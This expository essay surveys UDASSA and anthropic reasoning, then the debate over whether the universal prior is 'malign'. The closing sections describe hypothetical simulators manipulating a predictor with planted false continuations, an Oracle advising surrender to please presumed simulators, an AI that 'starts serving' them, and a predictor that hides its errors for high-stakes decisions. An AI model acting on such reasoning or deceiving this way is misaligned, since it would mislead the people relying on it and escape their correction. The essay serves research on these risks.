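Some people also hope that the theory will deal with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations, with false memories, and usually fall apart at once. In a universe that lasts long enough, they could vastly outnumber ordinary brains with the same experiences. Carlsmith compares this to a world that contains one copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and another in a library of every possible book. "The book on the pedestal" is a much shorter instruction than a shelf mark in the library, so a program that outputs *Hamlet* probably takes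 it from the pedestal.

David Matolcsi made a similar argument in a LessWrong series on infinite ethics, but a commenter called Kaarel found a shorter way to specify a Boltzmann brain. A program can first find the ordinary you and then search the later chaos for the first exact copy. This adds a fixed number of bits, however late the copy appears. If it adds 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of your weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thought the weight was still small enough to ignore, especially since you can do little for a Boltzmann brain. According to another comment, the choice of UTM matters here, because on a machine with the search built in, the Boltzmann brain could have the shorter program, and no later observation would reverse that.

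### A bet on the room number

Carlsmith doubted that anyone would bet on these weights. Suppose God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, erasing your memory in between, and that each time you care only about what happens during that waking. The number 2 has one more binary digit than 1, so under UDASSA you should give room 1 a probability of 75 percent. Someone offers you a bet that wins $30 if you are in room 1 and loses $70 if you are in room 2. The bet is worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you should take it. But every time God repeats the experiment, you win $30 in room 1 and lose $70 in room 2, for a total loss of $40. Relabelling the rooms 0 and 1 would make the odds even, because both numbers have one digit.

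A defender can reply that room numbers are an oversimplified example, and that the real shortest locators would differ much less in length from person to person. Carlsmith answers that a single extra symbol already reduces a person's weight by a factor of 3, and that it takes many symbols to tell many people apart. Smaller differences would also give less protection against the presumptuous philosopher. Weighting people equally in finite worlds and unequally in infinite ones doesn't work either, because you would have to know whether infinitely many other rooms exist before you could compare rooms 1 and 2.

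Dai's later view, that the weights express how much we care rather than what we believe, removes the magnetic souls. On this reading, someone who takes the bet values a dollar in room 1 three times as much as a dollar in room 2, and isn't wrong about where they are. Carlsmith considers this coherent but ethically dubious, like caring more about people with blond hair. The number 100 has seven binary digits, so an injury to the Joe in that room would count 1/729 as much as the same injury in room 1, even though the suffering is just as real. A lollipop for the Joe in room 1 might outweigh the loss of the other's arm.

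The reply also removes much of the reason for using the universal distribution. If we can choose our weights freely, we can leave out room numbers, and a short program is no longer a reason to care about anyone.

### The unknown locator

Carlsmith's deeper objection is that nobody knows what the shortest locator is, or therefore what the theory implies. He illustrates this with a deliberately absurd example. If a coin lands heads, God creates ten identical people in rooms numbered from left to right with the first ten primes. Their hats get larger from right to left. A pigeon on every second hat sings a Britney Spears song, each song less popular than the last, and one of the pigeons will someday invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates 90 such rooms, and the pigeons have extra-thick neurons made of gold.

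The probability of heads is 1/10 under SIA and 1/2 under SSA, which samples only within the actual world. Under UDASSA, the probability depends on whether the shortest program finds people by primes, hats, pigeons or something else. If the locators for all 100 people are equally long, it is 1/10. If the locator picks someone at random from the people in the world, it is 1/2. If the rooms had ordinary numbers, from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 90, locating people by room number would give about 44 percent.

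If you don't know the shortest claw, you could guess how it would weight people. You might as well treat the ten people in the heads world equally, since you can't tell which of them it would weight more heavily. But there is no such default for choosing between heads and tails, or for infinitely many rooms. Carlsmith contrasts such guesses with a quick estimate of how much a negative Covid test should change your mind. That estimate simplifies an ideal Bayesian calculation, while a guess about claws has no such connection to Solomonoff induction.

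The argument that thicker computers have more measure has the same weakness. Christiano's calculation works if the locator picks out atoms or points in space, because a thicker computer contains more of them. If the locator picks out computers or patterns of cause and effect, thickness makes no difference. A later LessWrong explainer assumed a locator that searches for the computer's pattern, and concluded that neither splitting a computer nor copying it changes the measure much. This contradicts both Christiano on thickness and Finney on copies, and the theory offers no practical way to decide who is right.

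Carlsmith also asks why you are not a quark. A program that already contains the laws of physics can pick out a particle with a short description, whereas "observer" is a complicated concept that philosophers still argue about. One would therefore expect the claw to bring up bits from the life of some low-numbered quark. A supporter who notices that they are a person can conclude that claws for people must be shorter than they look. Carlsmith replies that this is a retreat after a failed prediction. He concedes that SIA and SSA don't explain why you are an observer either, and isn't sure that this objection counts against UDASSA in particular. Finney had avoided the problem by comparing only objects of roughly our own kind, but with that restriction UDASSA can't explain why we are objects of that kind.

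Carlsmith granted that UDASSA might cope better than its rivals when it is unclear how many observers there are. He was less impressed by the argument that it avoids dogmatism by giving some weight to every way of choosing an observer, since anyone can divide their confidence among several theories. He also knew of no attempt to work out what it implies about the doomsday argument or about whether we live in a simulation without assuming a particular claw. Finney's 2005 predictions come closest to this, but they assume that locators are coordinates.

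### Putting everything in the locator

Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment, suggested dropping the division between world and claw. In her proposal, the world is always the same short program that runs every possible program a little at a time, so all the complexity goes into the claw. Another day, another country, another quantum branch and Middle-earth are all places within this single computation, and learning about the world means finding out where you are in it.

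Leake suspects that a place should get more weight if it comes up early in the computation or at steps that are easy to describe. For example, under one standard schedule, each program p gets a share of the running time proportional to 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length, so its step t comes up after roughly 2^|p| × t steps overall. Writing that number takes about |p| + log₂ t binary digits, so the locator's length includes the length of the world's program, as before, plus a small amount that depends on running time.

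The proposal makes the input-tape assumption unnecessary, but it depends even more on the part of the theory that nobody can calculate. Leake also found that the claw can't just look for a piece of text. If someone begins a sentence with "I'm from", the shortest continuation may be "Nuuk", but you are much more likely to hear "California". The weights have to apply to programs that produce you hearing the words, which still requires defining what counts as "you".

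### What happens to you next

In 2011, Dai had raised a different problem in his comments on Christiano's first post. We want to know what we will experience next, but UDASSA only assigns weights to separate observer-moments and does not link them into lives. Suppose someone copies you, and later copies the copy. You might have expected to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying had two results, or 1/3, because there are now three people. UDASSA doesn't determine which probability is right. Dai thought a consistent supporter would have to say that there is no such thing as remaining yourself or becoming the copy, and make decisions using the weights of the moments alone.

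In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), the physicist Markus Müller treats the link between moments as a law of nature. A "self state" is a pattern containing everything about you at one moment, including memories you aren't conscious of, and it has no location in any world. Müller's central postulate is that if you are in state x now, your chance of being in state y next is the probability a universal method of induction would assign to y, given x.

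In the simplest version, the "bit model", a self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds one more. If the current state is x, the chance that the next bit is b is P(xb)/P(x). Here P(x) is the probability that a UTM fed random bits prints something beginning with x, corrected so that the chances add up to 1. UDASSA instead uses the probability that the machine prints exactly x and stops, which contains no information about what follows x.

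In Dai's example, your chance of becoming the original is then a definite ratio for any given UTM. The ratio depends on how naturally each future continues your present state, and the number of copies alone doesn't determine it. But nobody can compute the ratio, and Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every UTM. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, acknowledge that the theory does not quite supply concrete numbers. Dai's question therefore has an answer under the theory, but we can't tell whether it is 1/2, 1/3 or something else.

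The bit model does explain why we seem to live in an orderly world. Let μ be any computable process that produces bits at random according to fixed rules, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Müller proved that, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), your chances will converge to those of μ as your string grows. Simple processes are therefore more likely to end up describing your chances. The process has to include your place in the world as well as the world itself, so it still needs a locator, in this case a program that follows one observer through life.

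Müller answers the Boltzmann brain problem by arguing that you are a pattern that both an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain represent. You are not identical to either brain, much as the number five is not identical to the fingers of either hand. You can still ask whether your next experience will be ordinary or chaotic, and he argues that induction strongly favours the ordinary one, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

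The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world, argues against this in his joint paper with Müller. In an earlier example of Müller's, an insect's state contains traces of the table edge it is about to fall off, even if the insect is unaware of them. McQueen argues that a Boltzmann brain's state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable and therefore probable. Müller replies that a typical Boltzmann brain is almost uncorrelated with its surroundings, so the coming noise can't be predicted from its state, and each particular noisy future is very improbable.

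Each noisy future can be improbable even when noise is certain, because there are so many of them. Any given run of 100 random bits, for example, has a probability of 2^(−100). For noise to be unlikely, the total probability of all noisy futures has to be small, which requires programs that switch from ordinary life to noise to be longer than programs that continue it. McQueen and Müller note that the informal argument conveys only the intuition, and that the technical question is whether a single short program makes both your past and the chaotic future typical.

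McQueen also asks what the theory assigns chances to. If a self jumps from one state to the next, then copying you leaves one copy with a self and the other without. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and Müller has removed the physical world that would normally do so. Müller answers that all the copies are equally conscious, that "what will happen to me next?" is a basic question, and that the theory doesn't need to define "me", just as working quantum physicists don't need to define "measurement". This position is consistent, but it treats as basic the link between moments that Dai found missing.

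The theorems also apply only to the bit model, as Sienicki stresses in an August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024). In that model a self state only grows, so nobody forgets anything. Müller calls this the "erasure problem" and is still looking for a version that allows forgetting and keeps the results.

### Infinite ethics

Matolcsi became interested in UDASSA through ethics, because comparing outcomes in an infinite world requires weights with a finite total. Without them, planting an apple tree seems pointless if infinitely many already exist, since the total stays the same. Or suppose there are infinitely many houses with four residents each. Three happy residents and one miserable one per house sounds better than one happy and three miserable, but you can turn either arrangement into the other just by moving people around.

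A sum over universes can be infinite even when each universe is weighted by its simplicity. Suppose that for every n there is a universe with an n-bit description and 2^n planets. Each universe has weight 2^(−n), so it contributes one weighted planet, and the sum over all n is infinite. UDASSA avoids this by also weighting the observer-moments within each universe.

A finite total weight also protects against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create an enormous number of happy people. Suppose you could buy an ice cream with the money instead, and the moments this would affect make up a fraction f of all the weight. The stranger's offer can then affect at most 1/f times as much weight. As long as there is a limit to how good a moment can be, making the promise bigger eventually stops making the offer more attractive.

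But people can change how easy they are to find. In 2011, a commenter asked Christiano whether living near a landmark, such as a supermassive black hole, would raise your measure. Christiano agreed that the theory has many effects of this kind, at least for landmarks that are easy to specify. Matolcsi, building on a comment by two other writers, imagines civilizations competing to build the largest golden obelisk, because "the civilization with the biggest obelisk" is a short description. Each would use large amounts of resources in the race, mostly to take weight from the others.

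In a stranger case, a civilization writes a program for an ideal world containing uploads of its members, then prints copies of the text across the galaxies. The program may be far too long to have much weight by itself, and the ideal world too large for anyone to simulate. But "run the most common text in the universe" is a short instruction, so printing the text that widely would give the ideal world much more weight.

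Matolcsi rejects the idea that the weights measure how real things are, since no observation could show how much reality the other side of the room has. He also rejects an idea he takes from Scott Garrabrant, that we should care more about simpler worlds. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he replaces UDASSA with "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". You choose several ways of distributing care over worlds and moments, give each a share of your total concern, and cap what each can contribute. For example, if filling the universe with joy has a 2 percent share, discovering that there are a hundred times as many stars doesn't raise that share to 200 percent.

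Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 percent of his care to mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to worlds he values for other reasons, such as their beauty, goodness or drama. But he estimates that about 99 percent of what his decisions can achieve lies in mathematically simple worlds, because ours looks like one and he has little idea how to help the others from here. He admits that the figures are more or less made up. His approach lets him refuse to count obelisks and plastered texts, but it leaves him without a formula. He thinks this is a small loss, because Carlsmith's coin toss had already shown that people who accept the formula can't use it to agree on the weights.

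## Whether the universal prior is malign: the argument from 2016 to 2026

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described agents who would want weight in order to control decisions in other universes, whereas the civilizations in Matolcsi's obelisk race want more weight for themselves. Someone who predicts with the universal distribution gives some weight to every program that could have produced their data, and some of these programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants can affect their program's output, they can affect the prediction. Writers on the subject call a prior "malign" if agents inside its own hypotheses can influence its predictions in this way.

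### Agents inside the hypotheses

Christiano imagines that we record a stream of bits from a camera, use Solomonoff induction to predict how the stream will continue, and base economically important decisions on the predictions. Every program whose output matches the recording so far is still a candidate, and the shortest ones have most of the weight.

One candidate program simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. It is fairly long because, besides the laws of physics, it has to specify a planet, a device on that planet, and the way the device turns light into bits.

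Another candidate simulates a different universe with very simple laws for a very long time. Christiano thinks Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably produce universes rich enough for life. Life evolves there and spreads, and the inhabitants eventually understand the physics of their universe. They notice that a very short program would generate it, so anyone elsewhere who uses the universal distribution must be giving that program weight.

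They don't know which part of their universe the program copies to its output, but they can work out which places a short program would be most likely to read, and then take control of them. In a universe that runs on a grid of cells, for example, one such place might be the only cell that was switched on at the start.

Next, they look for other universes where people base important decisions on the universal distribution. They simulate those people and write out the data that the people will see. Each correct bit eliminates rival programs while theirs survives. When a decision comes up that they care about, they write a false continuation. Their program may lose its weight once the real data arrives, but by then the people will have acted.

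### The cost of finding the camera

Unlike the honest program, the agents' program doesn't have to contain the camera's address. The agents find the camera by simulating other universes, which may take a long time, but the universal distribution doesn't penalize long running times.

If they choose their target at random from N data streams, their program matches any particular stream only one time in N, a penalty of log₂ N bits. They can keep N small by ignoring the insides of stars, clouds of dust, and cameras whose footage nobody will use for anything important. If only one stream in a quadrillion matters to them, ignoring the rest reduces the penalty by about 50 bits. Christiano calls this the "anthropic update". The honest program gets no such reduction, because the laws of physics don't favour places where someone is about to make a decision.

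The following numbers are invented, to show how the comparison works.

| Bits needed for | Honest program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Finding the camera | 250 | 0 |
| Reading the output channel | 0 | 30 |
| Choosing the target | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 550 | 430 |

The agents' program is 120 bits shorter than the honest program, so it has 2^120 times the weight, or about 10^36 times. The agents can therefore lie occasionally and still have more weight. Each time they assign a probability of 1/1000 to something that then happens, and the honest program assigned it probability 1, their lead shrinks by about 10 bits. They can do this about twelve times before the two programs have equal weight.

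As with Carlsmith's claw, nobody can estimate any of the quantities in the table, and we don't even have a complete theory of our own physics. The number of bits needed to choose a target is especially unclear, because it depends on how many people in all possible universes use the universal distribution and on which of their decisions matter to agents we know nothing about. If it were 230 instead of 100, the honest program would outweigh the malign one by a factor of about a thousand. Whether most civilizations would try matters much less, because if only one in a thousand did, that would add just 10 bits.

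### Writing on a tape nobody can see

One critic of the post objected that the agents cannot know what their program prints. A Turing machine can have an output tape that it only writes to, so nothing on the tape affects the simulated world. For every machine that prints 1 when some event happens, an equally simple machine prints 0 instead. The critic concluded that the agents cannot deliberately produce either output.

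Christiano replied that the agents don't need feedback. Suppose they encode the camera's data as pulses of light in two colours. A machine that reads the colours the wrong way round will print the data with every bit flipped, so it fails to match the camera and is ruled out. The remaining machines read the code as intended, so they will also print the lie as intended. The agents can also write in many places at once, whereas whoever installed the camera did nothing to make it easy for a short program to find. This seems to me a good answer to the symmetry objection, although it doesn't establish how many bits a usable channel takes.

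The critic also argued that a program could make the anthropic update without any agents who might lie, by searching directly for data streams that feed important decisions and predicting those. In a related exchange, one participant guessed that the agents' route takes about 96 bits and the direct route about 30, which would favour the harmless program by a factor of 2^66. Christiano thought the direct route would be much longer, because the program has to contain a description of the universal distribution itself, and even a simple computer is complicated to describe in its own language. A universe that happens to produce intelligent life may have a shorter description.

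### Xu's reconstruction

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains why a shortest program might take such a roundabout route. Xu imagines a language called python^10, which is Python except that every letter and digit outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to type exec, with each letter repeated ten times, and put a normal Python program in quotes. If python^10 had extra security features, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might pass through a universe whose inhabitants have their own plans for us.

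Xu also tried to estimate how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. In the most favourable language he found, the rule takes about 6 bytes. He allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, which makes 16 in total. His full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Our data would have to show that we are making an important decision with a particular version of the universal distribution, and he thinks showing this takes at least a million bytes.

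These figures suggest that the agents' program has plenty of room, but they don't give its odds against the honest program. Both programs have to match the same million bytes, and the estimate for the Game of Life leaves out the bits needed to choose our decision as the target.

The agents can improve their odds by choosing victims whose universal Turing machine (UTM) makes the agents' universe simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would qualify, which saves the agents 20 to 30 bits. The arbitrary choice of UTM, which troubled Finney and Dai, might also provide a defence. If we based it on very precise historical data, outsiders would have to simulate our history in detail to know which UTM we used.

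Xu considers several objections, including that a program that predicts correctly and then starts lying seems longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to lie. It contains only the laws of a universe, and the people who evolve there come up with the plan to lie. Xu is right about this, but the program still has to specify a universe where people make such a plan, which adds some bits to its length.

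Another objection is that agents with different values would pull our predictions in different directions, so their influences would cancel out. Xu answers that the simplest universe might outweigh all the others, or that few civilizations would care about the same decision. If 100 equally influential civilizations wanted to control the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1 percent, so usually at most one or two would interfere.

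### Can the agents simulate their victims?

In August 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked whether the argument makes sense at all, in a post indexed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. The agents live in a computable universe and the universal distribution is uncomputable, so they can only simulate people who use an approximation of it. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, because running a whole universe takes too long. But the agents' own program is extremely slow, so it would have little weight in the predictions they can study. On this view, they can influence the universal distribution itself but can't work out what influence they want.

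One reply was that you can influence a process without simulating it. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors sometimes change a system completely. In fluid dynamics, a model that ignores friction can be wrong about the air flow around a wing even when friction is tiny. In the malign prior argument, the agents approximate a prior that contains agents who approximate the prior, and so on. Nobody has shown that the errors stay small. The other side pointed to chess programs, which play well even if they assume that moves far ahead are random.

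The analogies are inconclusive. Agents could probably make some useful guesses about their victims, but Christiano's argument requires them to reproduce a long data stream exactly before they lie.

### The same argument without Solomonoff

Matolcsi thinks the discussion of Turing machines is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024), humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether to fight an alien civilization or give up some territory. War is clearly the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that other civilizations could easily run millions of simulations of an Oracle at a moment like this, so it is probably in a simulation. The simulators would want to influence real Oracles, and it estimates that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects them to show it a good outcome if humanity gives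 up the territory and a bad one if humanity fights, so it recommends giving up the territory.

In this version the simulators have most of the weight because they run many simulations, whereas in Christiano's version they might run only one, at a place in their universe that is easy to specify. Matolcsi needs Christiano's version for infinite universes, where one can't just count simulations. That version weights observer-moments in the same way as UDASSA, a weighting he found very odd at the time, though he had no better one to offer.

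Matolcsi thinks the Oracle went wrong mainly because it used probabilities where humanity needed expected values. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9 percent sure that it is in a small simulation where its advice affects one planet, but its advice would affect a million planets in the real world. Weighted by planets affected, the simulated case counts for 0.999 × 1, or about 1, and the real case for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, so humanity should want advice for the real case. A commenter concluded that one should build an Oracle to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world, and make it indifferent to its accuracy in simulations.

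This works well when the odds are a thousand to one. With the invented odds of 2^120 to one, the real case would have to matter about 10^36 times as much. An Oracle that ignores simulations altogether avoids that problem, but its makers would have to specify what counts as a simulation.

Some commenters doubted that the Oracle could learn anything about the simulators' values, since every kind of civilization might run simulations. Matolcsi answered that a little information is enough, and that all simulators would share at least one interest. They would want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and does it.

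Another commenter cited a comparison by Charlie Steiner, who wrote the 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." According to the commenter, the agents' advantage shrinks as more people use Solomonoff induction, because picking out one user becomes about as hard as finding that user in the universe. In the invented example, if there were 2^250 worthwhile targets, the agents would need 250 bits to choose one. Their total would be 580 bits, 30 more than the honest program's. Christiano's side can reply that only the targets the agents want to influence count, and that there may be few of these. If so, the danger is greatest for someone who is almost alone in using the universal distribution for a very important decision.

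### When the manipulated prediction is a correct belief

A supporter of UDASSA can deny that any of this is an attack. If most of the weight of your observer-moment comes from programs in which aliens are simulating you, UDASSA implies that you are probably in a simulation and are right to expect the aliens to interfere.

But this defends only the Oracle's beliefs about itself. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail to fool an Oracle. The Oracle concedes that this would be a good point if he existed. Under UDASSA, both can be right about their own situations. Short programs in the simulators' universe may output the Oracle's data but need not output the farmer's experiences, so most of his weight may still come from the honest program. He would then have no reason to follow advice meant for a simulated Oracle, even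 if the Oracle's beliefs about itself were accurate.

The defence also depends on the UTM. The agents look for people whose UTM favours the agents' universe. Someone with another UTM could correctly conclude from the same data, by their own standard, that they are not in a simulation. If the weights instead express how much we care, as Dai came to think, we can choose not to care much about the simulated cases.

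Cole Wyeth used to hold a similar view, that if the universal distribution gives the simulators serious weight, then so should we. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), he credits several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, with partly changing his mind. Solomonoff induction treats its data as coming from outside and does not assume that the predictor is a physical machine inside the universe. Under that prior, the data could come from the middle of a star. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators' program needs few of these bits, because simulators only care about decision-makers.

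We, however, already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves attached to a sensor. Wyeth considers this surprise a mistake in the universal distribution that agents could exploit. This is a problem for the "correct belief" defence because it gives a reason to think the weights are wrong that doesn't depend on disliking their consequences. A committed supporter of UDASSA could still say that being an observer is surprising, which is more or less what Carlsmith found when he asked why you are not a quark.

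Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. For it to succeed, the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about what happens in other universes. He also expects the simulations' total weight to fall over time, because a program has to specify when the simulators interfere. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so these moments become rarer as history goes on. Dai had argued that simulators could maintain that weight by stopping a simulation soon after interfering and starting another from a later, undisturbed point. Wyeth accepts that fear of interference might influence predictions for many years, particularly around important events.

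A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the problem is one of decision theory, because simulators interfere only if they benefit, and an agent that would never give in leaves them no reason to simulate it. Someone replied that this can't help, because an agent needs beliefs before it can choose, and to the agent a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world. The commenter answered that the agent's policy affects which worlds contain simulations of it, so the agent should take this into account when it forms its beliefs.

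I think the commenter is right about an agent that chooses its policy in advance, as in Dai's updateless decision theory, if the simulators can predict that policy. But the commenter's argument doesn't help someone who asks a Solomonoff predictor a question and acts on the answer, because the simulators hope to exploit that person's policy.

### AI systems

No AI system runs Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable. Xu accepts that the argument may therefore have no practical relevance. Matolcsi expects none of it to matter in the medium term and doesn't think training would produce an Oracle like his. Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and is unsure whether the question bears on AI alignment.

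A reviewer of Xu's post disagreed, arguing that the threat applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such an AI has to explain why it is this observer and not another. The reviewer illustrated this with a godlike being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. It decides that the best explanation is simulators who want to influence it, and starts serving them. Such an AI wouldn't have to simulate any other universe in detail, only estimate what kinds of civilization are common.

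Another commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent confident in such an argument, and suggested that an AI should stop and ask its supervisors when its motives conflict. The reviewer replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the malign hypotheses could still win because it would consider them astronomically more likely. That reply assumes the AI trusts its calculation completely. An AI that allows even a 5 percent chance that the whole argument is mistaken will never reach astronomical odds.

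Under Wyeth's post, one commenter proposed addressing the problem by considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This would bound the total prediction error, with the bound depending on the length of the best program that qualifies. Others replied that the limit on running time would exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the system would have to rely on whatever fast predictor it found. If that predictor had goals of its own, it could predict accurately for a long time and save its few errors for the decisions that mattered most, while staying within the error bound.

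This last possibility is closer to machine learning, where developers also search for a predictor that fits past data and then rely on it in new situations. According to Xu, Christiano uses roughly the same argument to claim that the prior implicit in neural networks is likely to generalize catastrophically. The bit-counting doesn't apply to neural networks, because training neither weights programs by length alone nor gives them unlimited time to run. Even so, a network's good record on past data wouldn't show why it had predicted well, or whether it would keep doing so when the stakes were higher.
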